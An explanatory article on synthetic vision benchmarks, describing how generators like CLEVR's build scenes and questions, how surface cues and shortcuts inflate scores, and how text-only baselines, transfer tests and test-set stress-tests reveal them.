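# Synthetic benchmarks and natural images: surface cues, transfer tests and what they show

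## Why vision models are tested on rendered scenes and diagrams

A vision benchmark is a set of images with questions about them and an answer key. Researchers run a model on it, count the correct answers, and use the count to compare models or argue about what a model can see. Some benchmarks use natural images, meaning photographs or video of real scenes. In a synthetic benchmark, a program called the generator samples a scene, draws or renders it, writes the question and supplies the correct answer. Most models now tested are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

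Testing vision algorithms on synthetic images is older than deep learning. In *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, Nikolenko (2019) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when researchers used computer-made images to evaluate algorithms for optical flow, the apparent motion of each point between one video frame and the next. Optical flow is very hard to label by hand and hard to measure directly with sensors, but a program that moved the objects already has the motion of every pixel. Much the same reasoning holds today. *LychSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for vision research, notes that synthetic benchmarks are widely used despite the gap between synthetic and real data because they offer control and exact 3D labels.

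The gap between rendered and natural images matters because few people want a vision model for interpreting rendered scenes. How much it matters depends on what the benchmark's designer controlled, how the model was prepared for the test, and what someone wants to conclude from the score.

### How CLEVR is made

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) clearly shows each step of its method. The benchmark has 100,000 images and about a million questions. Its name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

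The generator begins with a scene graph, a data structure that lists the objects in a scene, their attributes and the spatial relations between them. It samples three to ten objects. Each is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The generator prevents objects from intersecting, keeps each at least partly visible, and leaves small margins between them so that "left of" is rarely ambiguous. One object is "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the graph as a picture, with small random shifts in the lights and camera.

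The questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and an average of four English phrasings. For example, "How many red things are there?" corresponds to a program that takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The generator runs this program on the scene graph to get the answer, without anyone looking at the picture.

Filling in templates at random would produce many ambiguous or needlessly complicated questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are there, and if the scene has only one cube, mentioning the sphere is unnecessary. The generator uses a search procedure to avoid both kinds of question. It also discards surplus questions until the answers within each question family are roughly evenly spread, so that always answering "yes" scores about as well as always answering "no".

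### What control buys

The most obvious advantage of rendered images is exact labels, because the renderer can output each object's precise outline at no extra cost. Nikolenko points out that the hand-drawn outlines in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are rough polygons, and guesses that correcting them all would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Answers are harder to balance with photographs than with rendered scenes. The effect of balancing can be seen in the text-only score, which is the score a model gets without the image. On CLEVR's questions about size, colour, material and shape, a model without the image scored close to 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 33.3%, which is what guessing yields with two, eight, two and three options. By contrast, *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) cites earlier work in which vision-language models scored above 40% on multiple-choice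 benchmarks such as MMMU without processing the image.

A generator can also change one feature of an image and keep the rest fixed. Arnould and colleagues render chess pieces and playing cards in Blender and compare the method to an eye examination. To test counting under blur, they render several images for each combination of one to four objects and five levels of blur, with the camera and table unchanged. If accuracy falls as the blur increases, the blur is the likely cause. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) applies the idea to 1,404 matched pairs of physics videos. One video in each pair has a definite answer, and the other differs by a single change that removes it, such as a wall in front of the collision. A model that answers "I don't know" to both videos is overcautious, which a tester could not detect without the pairing.

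Another reason to use rendered scenes is that testers can generate ones the model has not seen. Vision-language models train on enormous amounts of web data, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) observe in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that many items in recent expert-level benchmarks come from exams, textbooks and widely available web pages. Testers must then estimate afterwards how much of the test a model has already seen. Pramono and colleagues call generated scenes "novel by construction", which is true of scenes made after the model's training ended. Images that have been online for years may already be in the training data, so a tester who wants novel scenes has to run the generator again. Even then, only the arrangement of objects is new, and a new CLEVR scene has the same visual style as earlier ones.

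### The price, from NLVR to NLVR2

Two benchmarks from the same Cornell researchers set the same task, one with drawn shapes and the other with photographs. The model must classify a sentence as true or false of what is shown.

The earlier one, NLVR, comes from *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017). Each image has three boxes holding triangles, squares and circles in three colours. A generator made two images at random, then made two more by reshuffling the objects of the first pair among the boxes. A human writer had to produce one sentence that was true of the first two images and false of the reshuffled ones. Since both pairs contained the same objects, "there is a yellow square" could not tell the pairs apart, and writers had to describe arrangement with sentences such as "There is a box with 2 triangles of same color nearly touching each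 other." On the public test set, a text-only model scored 57.2%, compared with 56.2% for always answering "true".

NLVR lacked variety, and its sentences use only 262 distinct words in total. In *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced NLVR2, which replaced the drawings with pairs of web photographs and increased the vocabulary to 7,457 words. The total cost rose from $5,526 to $19,133, but NLVR2 has more than seven times as many sentences, so expense was not the main drawback of using photographs.

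NLVR2's use of photographs gave its designers less control than they had in NLVR, because the objects in a photograph can't be reshuffled. In about 13% of NLVR2 examples, the sentence mentions an object that appears only in the images the writer selected as true, which NLVR's reshuffling had ruled out. Each sentence still appears with both labels, so a model given only the text scores no better than guessing. But the writers chose which photographs to make their sentences true of, and those choices could introduce bias. In *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, Suhr and Artzi (2019) looked at image pairs that occur twice in the training data and found the same label both times in 62.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%. They calculated that a system that ignored the sentence and knew each pair's usual label could reach 83.5% on the development set, a deliberate worst case that counts every pair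 appearing only once as correct. The two models they tested lost at most 1.4 points on a subset free of the bias, so those models were making little use of it. Still, photographs have regularities of their own, and designers who switch to them lose some of the means of removing those regularities.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

The intended relation is what the designer wants the model to perceive or infer. In the CLEVR question "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?", it is the position of the cubes relative to the red thing. A surface cue is any other feature that correlates with the right answer in the benchmark. CLEVR contains one despite attempts to balance it. A text-only model scored 60% on yes-or-no questions of this type, where guessing gives 50%. Johnson and colleagues suspect the cue is question length, because a longer description such as "large red cube" fits fewer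 objects, which makes "no" more likely to be the answer.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on surface cues and fails when those cues no longer match the answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern but fell to random guessing on images that broke it, because it had learned to use the objects' location and ignore their shape.

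The first of those tests uses a standard split, meaning that the same generator made the new images under the same rules as the training images. A model can solve it equally well in at least three ways: by judging shape, by judging position, or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). Even a perfect score on a standard split cannot show which one the model used.

Designers can often use the same generator to test whether a model has learned the intended rule or a surface cue. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes in which cubes had one of four colours and cylinders had one of four others, then tested them on scenes with the two palettes swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, their strongest model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51%.

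A transfer test uses images from outside the generator, usually natural ones, to see whether the synthetic result holds for them. *KamonBench* (2026) includes a small one. Four models trained on generated Japanese family crests did poorly on 114 historical and Wikimedia images of crests, but far better on synthetic crests matched to the same descriptions. For 111 of the 114 images, every element the models had to name had appeared in training, so unfamiliar content explains little of the failure.

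### Two ways for a model to arrive at the test

People often cause confusion by discussing surface cues without distinguishing fine-tuned models, which have had further training on examples of the task, from zero-shot models, which have not. The colour-swap result came from models trained on CLEVR-style scenes, while the general models in BYO-Eval count chess pieces zero-shot.

CLEVR's training set has almost 700,000 questions. A model that trains on them can learn any regularity that reduces its error, including ones the designer never noticed. A zero-shot model hasn't trained on the benchmark it is tested on, so it can't have learned from it that, for example, stars appear only in two corners. It relies mostly on habits and knowledge from its earlier training. On a rendered 4×4 chessboard, Arnould and colleagues found that LLaMA-4-Scout, a general model from Meta, kept placing the piece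 in rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it defaulted to the usual 8×8 board from its earlier training.

When asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has, vision-language models often answer "2". To find out whether the models could not count or were relying on what they had learned about birds, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put solved examples into the prompt, using edited and AI-generated pictures. With sixteen examples, the largest model in the Qwen3-VL family gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectation and only 2.9 on pictures that agree with it. Much of the ability to count was already there, but expectation had been overriding it. Zero-shot accuracy was high on plain abstract stimuli, which suggest no expected answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026),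 which tested eleven open models, found that a model's answer depends on both the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation.

If a model was fine-tuned, the first thing to check is the generator, whereas if it was tested zero-shot, the first thing to check is whether the subject matter of the images invites a stock answer. The distinction can blur because developers also train general models on rendered scenes. *LychSim*, for example, offers the same simulator for diagnosing vision-language models and for producing their training data. A tester therefore needs to know what a model trained on to be sure that a test is zero-shot.

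### Three claims a score can serve

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose scores, together with added assumptions, yield an inference. If the test items are independent of the model, numerous enough and drawn independently from one distribution, a model's score estimates how it would do on further items from that distribution. A program that generates images meets these conditions more easily than almost any other source. But the estimate covers only images from that program, and any broader claim needs further assumptions.

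Some tests use simple drawings to show that a model fails even in an easy case. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of that year seven very easy tasks based on drawings, such as saying whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58.07%. The claim that they fail in easy cases doesn't depend on whether overlapping circles appear in photographs. Another explanation for the failure could undermine it, so the researchers varied image resolution and line width. They also found that the models' image-processing components held enough information to solve the tasks, so the models were failing to turn that information into an answer. The claim covers only those models, and later ones need their own test. A model that fails on the drawings may still succeed on photographs, where context may help.

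Some studies claim that a model uses a particular process. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), for example, concerns binding, the ability to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. If a model binds poorly, its errors should depend on which features the objects share as well as on how many objects there are. The study therefore counts sets of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, then fine-tuned models to point to objects by their coordinates, which eliminated the binding errors. A different process, or a surface cue, could produce the same errors. More controlled images are the natural way to test for these alternatives, since photographs would usually make the comparison less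 clear.

The claim that a model will do well on natural images is what Freiesleben and Zezulka call an extrapolation inference, a step from one learning problem to others. Of the three claims, only this one directly needs a transfer test, because no test on the generator's own images can confirm it. Even similar average errors on real and synthetic images can mislead. Nikolenko describes an optical flow study in which real and high-quality synthetic images gave about the same mean error, but the errors were in different parts of the picture. Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on CLEVR, their own benchmark, "is not an end goal in itself". They pointed out that a hand-written program with the rules of the CLEVR world built in might do well on it and be useless elsewhere.

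## How generated images and questions give away their answers

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can tell when the shadow in a picture falls the wrong way. To make a violated image, the generator removes the correct shadow and pastes in one pointing in another direction. This compositing can leave a halo, a thin rim of pixels that match neither the shadow nor the ground. Say the halo appears in 95% of violated images and 5% of clean ones, and the benchmark has equal numbers of both. The direction of the shadow is the intended relation, and the halo is a surface cue.

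Training adjusts a model so that more of its answers match the answer key, which contains no reasons. The halo and the shadow point to the same label on 95% of the images. On those images, a model that answers "violated" whenever it detects a halo gets the same reward as one that works out where the light is coming from. The second method is harder and gets more reward only on the other 5%.

Now take a model that detects the intended relation in 60% of images, with or without a halo, and follows the halo in the rest. Its expected accuracy is

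0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.98.

If the designer remakes the test so that the halo is equally common in both classes, following it gives the right answer half the time, and accuracy falls to

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80.

The original test is also poor at distinguishing between models. A model that ignores shadows and always follows the halo scores 95% on it, three points below a model that can read most shadows. On the remade test the gap is thirty points. The halo also removes most of the benefit of learning to read shadows. A model that guessed on the 40% of images it couldn't read would gain 20 points by learning to read them, but if it already followed the halo on those images, it would gain only 2.

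Geirhos and colleagues make the same argument about their stars and moons, since nothing in the training images showed that shape, rather than location, was the intended feature. A network trained to separate classes can use any feature that separates them, without learning what else makes up the object. Standard networks rely so heavily on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". The model's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

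Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such regularities. Running a generator for longer, for example, produces more images with the same halo.

This applies most directly to fine-tuned models, but a zero-shot model may have learned from edited photographs that such rims are a sign of tampering.

### Skewed sampling

A generator samples the position, size, colour and number of objects, and any of these can end up correlated with the answer. A well-known example of skewed sampling comes from real medical images. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues recount that it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It could therefore predict reasonably well while learning little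 about pneumonia.

Balancing the answers does not remove these cues. The shadow benchmark has equal numbers of violated and clean images, but the halo still distinguishes them. CLEVR also has balanced answers, but question length still seems to help predict some of them. The designer has to balance each feature against the answer, which is harder because it requires a list of the features that might matter.

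One way to keep a feature from giving away the answer is to sample the two together, as Kim, Ricci and Serre did in *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018). Their images contain small square patterns of black and white pixels. Each image can serve two questions: whether any two patterns are identical, and whether the patterns lie side by side or one above the other. The generator first picks one of the four combinations of answers, each with equal probability, and then draws an image to fit. A model therefore can't use the arrangement to predict whether the patterns match. Because both questions use the same images, a difference in how well networks learn them can't come from the images.

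### One construction method per label

The halo appears because the generator makes violated images differently from clean ones. Many generators do this, since the simplest way to produce two answer classes is to write a separate procedure for each.

The same-different task, which asks whether two objects in an image are identical, offers several examples. Researchers like the task because the answer doesn't depend on what the objects are. In Nautilus, Matthew Ricci of Brown University describes it as the simplest question about an image that has nothing to do with the image's features. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, created nine sets of images for it. In the "scrambled" set, a "same" image shows two identical regular polygons. To make a "different" image, the generator copies a polygon, cuts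 the copy into sections and scatters them around its centre. A model can solve this set without comparing the two objects, because an image with a broken polygon is always "different".

A later result fits this suspicion. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on Puebla and Bowers's nine sets and the original one. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance level (50%), but one with only two convolutional layers reached 99% on the scrambled set and 80% on a set of bent lines. Gupta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks do well on these two sets because both consist of straight lines and right angles. The broken polygon seems at least as good an explanation for the scrambled set, but it does not explain the bent lines, where neither object on its own gives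 away the answer.

The "same" class has a construction method as well, which is usually to draw a shape and paste an exact copy elsewhere. This leaves a trace in the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If F(ω) is the transform of one shape and d is the displacement between the two copies, the pair has the amplitude

|F(ω)(1 + e^(−iω·d))| = 2|F(ω)| |cos(ω·d/2)|.

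Two identical shapes in a picture produce regular dark bands in its amplitude spectrum, because the spectrum contains a cosine factor that drops to zero at evenly spaced frequencies. Two different shapes generally do not produce these bands. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a method that gave a learning algorithm the amplitude spectrum instead of the picture and solved many same-different problems from 20 training images. Deep networks trained on the pictures themselves had needed 400,000 images to exceed 95% accuracy on four of these problems.

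Whether the bands count as a surface cue depends on what the designer means by "same". If it means an exact copy, the spectrum measures the intended relation quite directly. If it means the same kind of object, such as two mugs on a table, the bands are useless because the mugs will differ in rotation and lighting. A designer can check whether a model relies on the bands with a construction shift, a test split that produces the same answer class by a method absent from training. An appearance shift would leave the bands in place because it changes the objects, materials or lighting but keeps the method.

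### Narrow families of shapes

If a generator draws only a few kinds of object, a model can learn facts about those objects that happen to be enough to answer the question. Researchers have long argued about this problem in the same-different task.

Kim and colleagues began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a 2011 set of 23 problems that use simple closed curves. For each problem they generated a million training images and a million test images, and trained nine convolutional networks of different sizes. The networks learned many of the problems about position, such as whether two shapes touch, but on some same-different problems even the best network barely beat guessing. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, note that people had learned the hardest of these, in which one shape is a mirror image of the other, from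 about six examples on average.

Kim and colleagues then used their pixel patterns to examine what the networks had learned. They reasoned that a network that had learned to compare two patterns should find the task about equally easy however large the area in which the patterns could appear. They varied the width of the area from 30 to 180 pixels and trained a new network for each width, on 20 million images. Networks learned the arrangement question almost at once at every width. On the same-different question, more than half of the training runs never started learning when the area was wider than 60 pixels. Enlarging the patterns from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels made little difference, even though it raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to over 500 trillion, so the networks were probably not memorising individual patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks were building a separate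 template for each pair of positions, which subtracts one region from the other and checks whether anything is left.

Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network, which processes features from every pair of image locations. It had done well on sort-of-CLEVR, a simplified version of CLEVR with two shapes and six colours, and therefore only 12 possible objects. They made 12 training sets, each missing one combination of shape and colour. The set without cyan squares, for example, still contained cyan circles and green squares. The network learned to classify pairs of objects from the training set as matching or not, but on average this did not carry over to the missing combination. With so few objects, a network can score well by learning which particular pairs match.

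#### Wider tests of the same relation

Other researchers soon found that deeper networks could solve the original SVRT same-different problem. Puebla and Bowers asked whether those networks had learned the relation in general or only for thin black squiggles. They fine-tuned versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, on 28,000 of the original images and tested them on the nine new sets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

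Every network scored above 0.9 on new images from the original generator. The best ResNet-50 also scored above 0.8 on irregular polygons, regular polygons and open outlines, which look much like the training images. On coloured outlines, filled shapes, bent lines and arrows it scored 0.7 or less. A line's colour does not affect whether two shapes match, so the network had evidently learned something narrower than that relation. Training on all the image types except the one used for testing helped, but every model still did poorly on the bent lines. A follow-up, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023), tested newer designs with built-in mechanisms for separating or attending to objects. Some did better on the harder sets, but none did well on all 14.

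Puebla and Bowers concluded in 2022 that the deep convolutional networks of the time could not learn same-different relations. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) showed that the result depended heavily on the model and its earlier training. Their best model was a vision transformer, a type of network whose first layer can compare any two patches of an image. It came from CLIP, which had been trained to match 400 million images with their captions. After fine-tuning on 6,400 images of black squiggles, it scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured and textured shapes, and 96.7% on photographs of objects against a white background.

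Fine-tuning on the photographs worked much less well. The resulting model scored 100% on new photographs but 50% on squiggles, probably because it relied on a surface cue. In the set of coloured shapes, for instance, "different" objects differ in shape, colour and texture, so comparing any one of these is enough. Tartaglini and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on that set and tested it on pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. It called 89% of them "same". A model fine-tuned on plain grey versions of the shapes called 2% of them "same". The grey shapes look less like natural images, but the model can compare them only by shape.

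All of these "same" pairs were exact copies, so a model could match pixels without comparing whole objects. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore rendered 1,024 photorealistic images of 3D objects on a table, rotating each object separately so that no two matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP vision transformers reached median accuracies of 80–90% without any training on 3D objects. Because the test changed how the pairs were constructed as well as how they looked, this is good evidence that the models had learned more than to detect exact copies. However, the images were still rendered, from only 16 objects, and other kinds of network, including a convolutional one with CLIP pretraining, did not generalise consistently. Even the most successful recipe was sensitive to chance, as one of five fine-tuning runs on squiggles did substantially worse than the others on new kinds of image.

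Pretraining on a huge collection of images turned out not to be essential. Gupta and colleagues took the same small convolutional networks that had stayed at chance and changed only the training algorithm. Ordinary training looks for network weights φ that minimise the total error over all image types t:

Σ L_t(φ).

Their method, a form of meta-learning, looks for starting weights θ that give a low error after a step of practice on a few images of one type:

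Σ L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

where α sets the size of the step. In each round the network practises on four to ten images and then has to classify three others. A detail that helps only with the practice images earns nothing, which pushes the network towards features that carry over. Both methods used exactly the same images. When Gupta and colleagues held out one image type at a time, a meta-trained network with six convolutional layers scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten.

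The three exceptions, the arrows, the bent lines and the scrambled polygons, are also the only sets in which the generator makes "different" pairs by rearranging the parts of one object. In the other seven, it draws a second shape. When Gupta and colleagues held out one of the three, the network still trained on the other two, but each set rearranges parts in its own way, so what the network learned from two of them may not carry over to the third. The pairs in these sets are also more alike, so they could just be harder. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, testing only on new colours and outlines would have missed the weakness.

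Current vision-language models can also learn to compare unfamiliar shapes. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports fine-tuning two small models, from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, to find matching shapes in one family of squiggles. They were nearly perfect on unseen squiggles of similar or lower complexity, and they also generalised to mazes, whose straight walls look nothing like the training shapes. A failure on squiggles in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of what models can learn now. Benchmarks still need tests on new families of shapes, because such tests revealed both the early failures and the later successes.

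### Labels and topics that call up background knowledge

Cues can come from an image's subject matter as well as from the generator's statistics. If a diagram of a food web contains a fish and some krill, a model may use prior knowledge to answer which eats which, without following the arrow. This matters most for zero-shot models. Wang and colleagues found the same reliance on prior knowledge when models counted the legs of a three-legged peacock.

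In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested models on synthetic and real diagrams. A generator made each synthetic diagram by picking two to nine entities, such as "cow", from a list of 377 and drawing arrows between them at random. The 1,001 real diagrams came from existing datasets and covered six sciences, including ecology and geology. All questions were multiple choice with four options. Some asked about the entities in a diagram, and others about the relations between them.

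The nine models Hou and colleagues tested were good at naming entities. They were much worse at recognising relations in the synthetic diagrams, where they picked out the connected pair 58.9% of the time on average. Their average accuracy on relations rose to 68.7% with real diagrams. Hou and colleagues had expected real diagrams to be harder, since they are more cluttered and the questions also required scientific knowledge.

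They suspected that the models were answering from background knowledge, and tested this in two ways. First, they added knowledge to the synthetic diagrams by changing the generator to draw arrows only between things with related names, as measured by the similarity of their word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used). Second, they asked questions about the real diagrams that needed no outside knowledge, such as which entity is connected to the fish.

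| Diagrams | Relation questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random arrows | No knowledge needed | 58.9% |
| Synthetic, arrows between related things | No knowledge needed | 70.9% |
| Real | No knowledge needed | 60.0% |
| Real | Knowledge needed | 68.7% |

The advantage of real diagrams almost disappears when questions don't require knowledge, and a similar advantage appears in synthetic diagrams when the arrows agree with a model's prior knowledge. Accuracy on entity questions was similar whether they required knowledge (82.6%) or not (79.7%), so the extra accuracy is mostly specific to relations. It is also specific to recognising relations, since adding related arrows to the synthetic diagrams raised average accuracy only from 52.6% to 53.3% when models had to count connections, presumably because prior knowledge that cows eat grass doesn't help a model count arrows.

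The comparison within the real diagrams is less controlled than the one within the synthetic diagrams, because "Which is not the predator of Krill?" and "Which entity is connected to Fish?" differ in wording and in what the wrong options look like, as well as in whether they need knowledge. A small case study supports the same explanation more directly. Hou and colleagues removed the arrows from one food web and asked GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, the same questions. It gave the same answers, and it did so again when they replaced the arrows with random ones that made those answers wrong. The study covered only one diagram and one model, but its method is good for any benchmark with meaningful labels.

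The generated diagrams were the stricter test in these results, contrary to the usual worry about synthetic benchmarks. Their arrows were random, so background knowledge did not help a model answer, while the real diagrams contained the cue. A model that does better on real images than on synthetic ones may be using context that it will also have in practice, or it may be ignoring the part of the image that the question is about.

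#### Three shortcuts in Wikipedia diagrams

Two of the same researchers later worked with others to try to measure how much different shortcuts contribute. For *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025), they collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia and tested 15 open models on 1,500 of them. They chose Wikipedia because models have probably trained on it, which should make shortcuts easy to find. Google's Gemini wrote the questions and broke each diagram down into simple facts, each linking two things by a relation.

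To estimate visual memorisation, meaning that a model recalls a picture from its training, they redrew each diagram's facts as a plain graph and compared accuracy on the two versions. Their estimate was about 2 percentage points. Models did slightly better on the originals, even though the graphs were cleaner. Memorisation may explain the difference, but the graphs may also have left out information. Four people who checked a sample judged the list of facts complete for between 71% and 86% of diagrams.

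The estimate for knowledge recall was about 5 points. Models averaged 80.6% on questions about which entities appear in the diagram and 86–88% on questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning. Chi and colleagues infer that models answered some of the latter questions from memory, since a model would seem to need to identify the entities before it can reason about them. This is the weakest of the three measurements, because the entity questions may have been harder. The paper is also inconsistent about model size. Its results for the Qwen family show a smaller gap in larger models, but its summary of the section describes the shortcut as more pronounced in them.

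The largest estimate, about 15 points, was for what they call the Clever Hans shortcut, in which a model answers from patterns in the wording of the question and its options. They measured it by replacing the diagram with a blank image, where guessing among four options would score 25%. They had already discarded questions that could be answered without the image, but their filter evidently missed cues that other models could use. This is a reason to run such text-only checks with several models.

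The three estimates come from different comparisons, so their sum is not the share of a model's score due to shortcuts. They do suggest that people who build diagram benchmarks should worry about their questions at least as much as their pictures.

#### Whether image encoders register arrows

Models may rely on a diagram's labels and layout because their image encoders pass on too little information about its arrows. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues, 2025) starts from a demonstration with GPT-4o. The model described a diagram correctly when the arrows ran from top to bottom, as they usually do in a hierarchy, or when the labels suggested the relation, but failed when neither clue was available.

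They then built a generator that removes both clues. The labels are single letters from A to H, each possible arrow appears with the same fixed probability, and a random starting layout determines where the letters go. To test what information CLIP's image encoders capture, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the encoders' output. It identified which letters were present at least 96% of the time, but identified an arrow's direction only 51–52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Further training on 90,000 of the generated diagrams with matching descriptions raised accuracy on direction to 86%.

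By contrast, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that image encoders held enough information to solve the simple drawing tasks in their study. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ, and an encoder may retain whether two lines cross but lose which end of a line has an arrowhead. If the encoder's output lacks direction, a model can do little except infer it from the labels or the layout. However, a simple classifier can miss information that a more complex one would find, so the 51% result does not prove that the output contained no information about direction.

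In another test, models had to list every arrow in a diagram. Terashita and colleagues scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model listed. GPT-4o scored 0.500 zero-shot, which is what a model would average if it found every line but picked each arrow's direction at random. The larger retrained encoder, with a text generator trained on the same kind of diagram, scored 0.966. Much of that lead could come from training on the task, because the same text generator scored 0.668 with the original encoder.

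Terashita and colleagues credit the improvement to the removal of clues from text and position. Their experiment shows that an encoder can learn arrow direction from diagrams without those clues. To show that removing the clues caused the improvement, they would also have needed to train an encoder on equally many diagrams with the clues left in.

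## Checking a benchmark for surface cues before using it

The easiest way to look for surface cues is to run the benchmark without the images. If a model still does well, it either learned the answers in training or can infer them from cues in the questions. A low text-only score is less informative, because a model might still learn cues from the text if fine-tuned, and the images may contain cues of their own.

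### Withholding the image

A text-only score means little without a comparison to what guessing would achieve. Random guessing is the usual comparison, but it is too lenient when some answers are more common than others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) presents BedBench, a generated benchmark of 13 tasks, most of them about objects built from coloured blocks. Without the images, all three models tested gave the same answer to every question in two of the tasks. Always answering "0" scored 51% on one, and always answering "3" scored 43% on the other. The study therefore reports the score from always giving each task's most common answer, which averages 36.7% across the tasks. The best model scored 51.5% with images, only 14.8 points higher.

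The position of the correct answer can also be a cue. In one version of BedBench's volume task, the correct answer was always the third of five options. When given no images, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, chose the third option every time and scored 100%. It had no training on the task, so it probably favoured the middle option. Shuffling the options removes this cue.

Models score high on many established benchmarks from the text alone. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models only the text of 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions.

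A model's score without images depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, either leaving out the image without comment or telling the model that it was missing and asking for a guess. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. When the prompt does not mention that the image is missing, models often describe one that does not exist and answer from the description. Asadi and colleagues suspect that this lets a model use patterns that it does not use when guessing openly, although they did not identify the mechanism. A tester who only asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone.

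If a model refuses to answer questions when the images are removed, counting those refusals as wrong makes the benchmark seem to depend on its images more than it does. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 10.3% of questions when it had the images and on 67.5% when it didn't.

#### How much of the score is left

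Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when they lost access to the images. This figure is easy to over-read because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its score. But random guessing among four options would have kept 33%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives

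(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 0.45.

By this measure, the text accounts for a little under half of the model's gain over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

Chance also makes it harder to identify individual questions that don't need an image. Degtiarev and colleagues examined MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions whose designers had already filtered out those that language models could answer from the text. On 20.2% of the questions, three models had the same average accuracy with and without the image. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the text-only results among the questions 999 times. An average of 17.0% of the questions still matched, so only the remaining 3.2 percentage points are evidence about the questions themselves.

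Even those points don't show that the text reveals the answer. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 matching questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The excess over chance was largest in science and mathematics, where background knowledge could plausibly replace the image, and absent in questions about a picture's general content.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

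Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a check for regularities in the text that a zero-shot model would miss but a fine-tuned one could learn. They call it the Test-set Stress-Test, and it works as follows:

1. Split the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds, without images.
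3. Score the model on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has served once as the test, then average the scores.
5. Subtract the same model's average score before fine-tuning.

If s₀(x) is the score on question x before fine-tuning and s(x) is the score from the model trained on the other folds, the result for n questions is

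Δ = (1/n) Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)].

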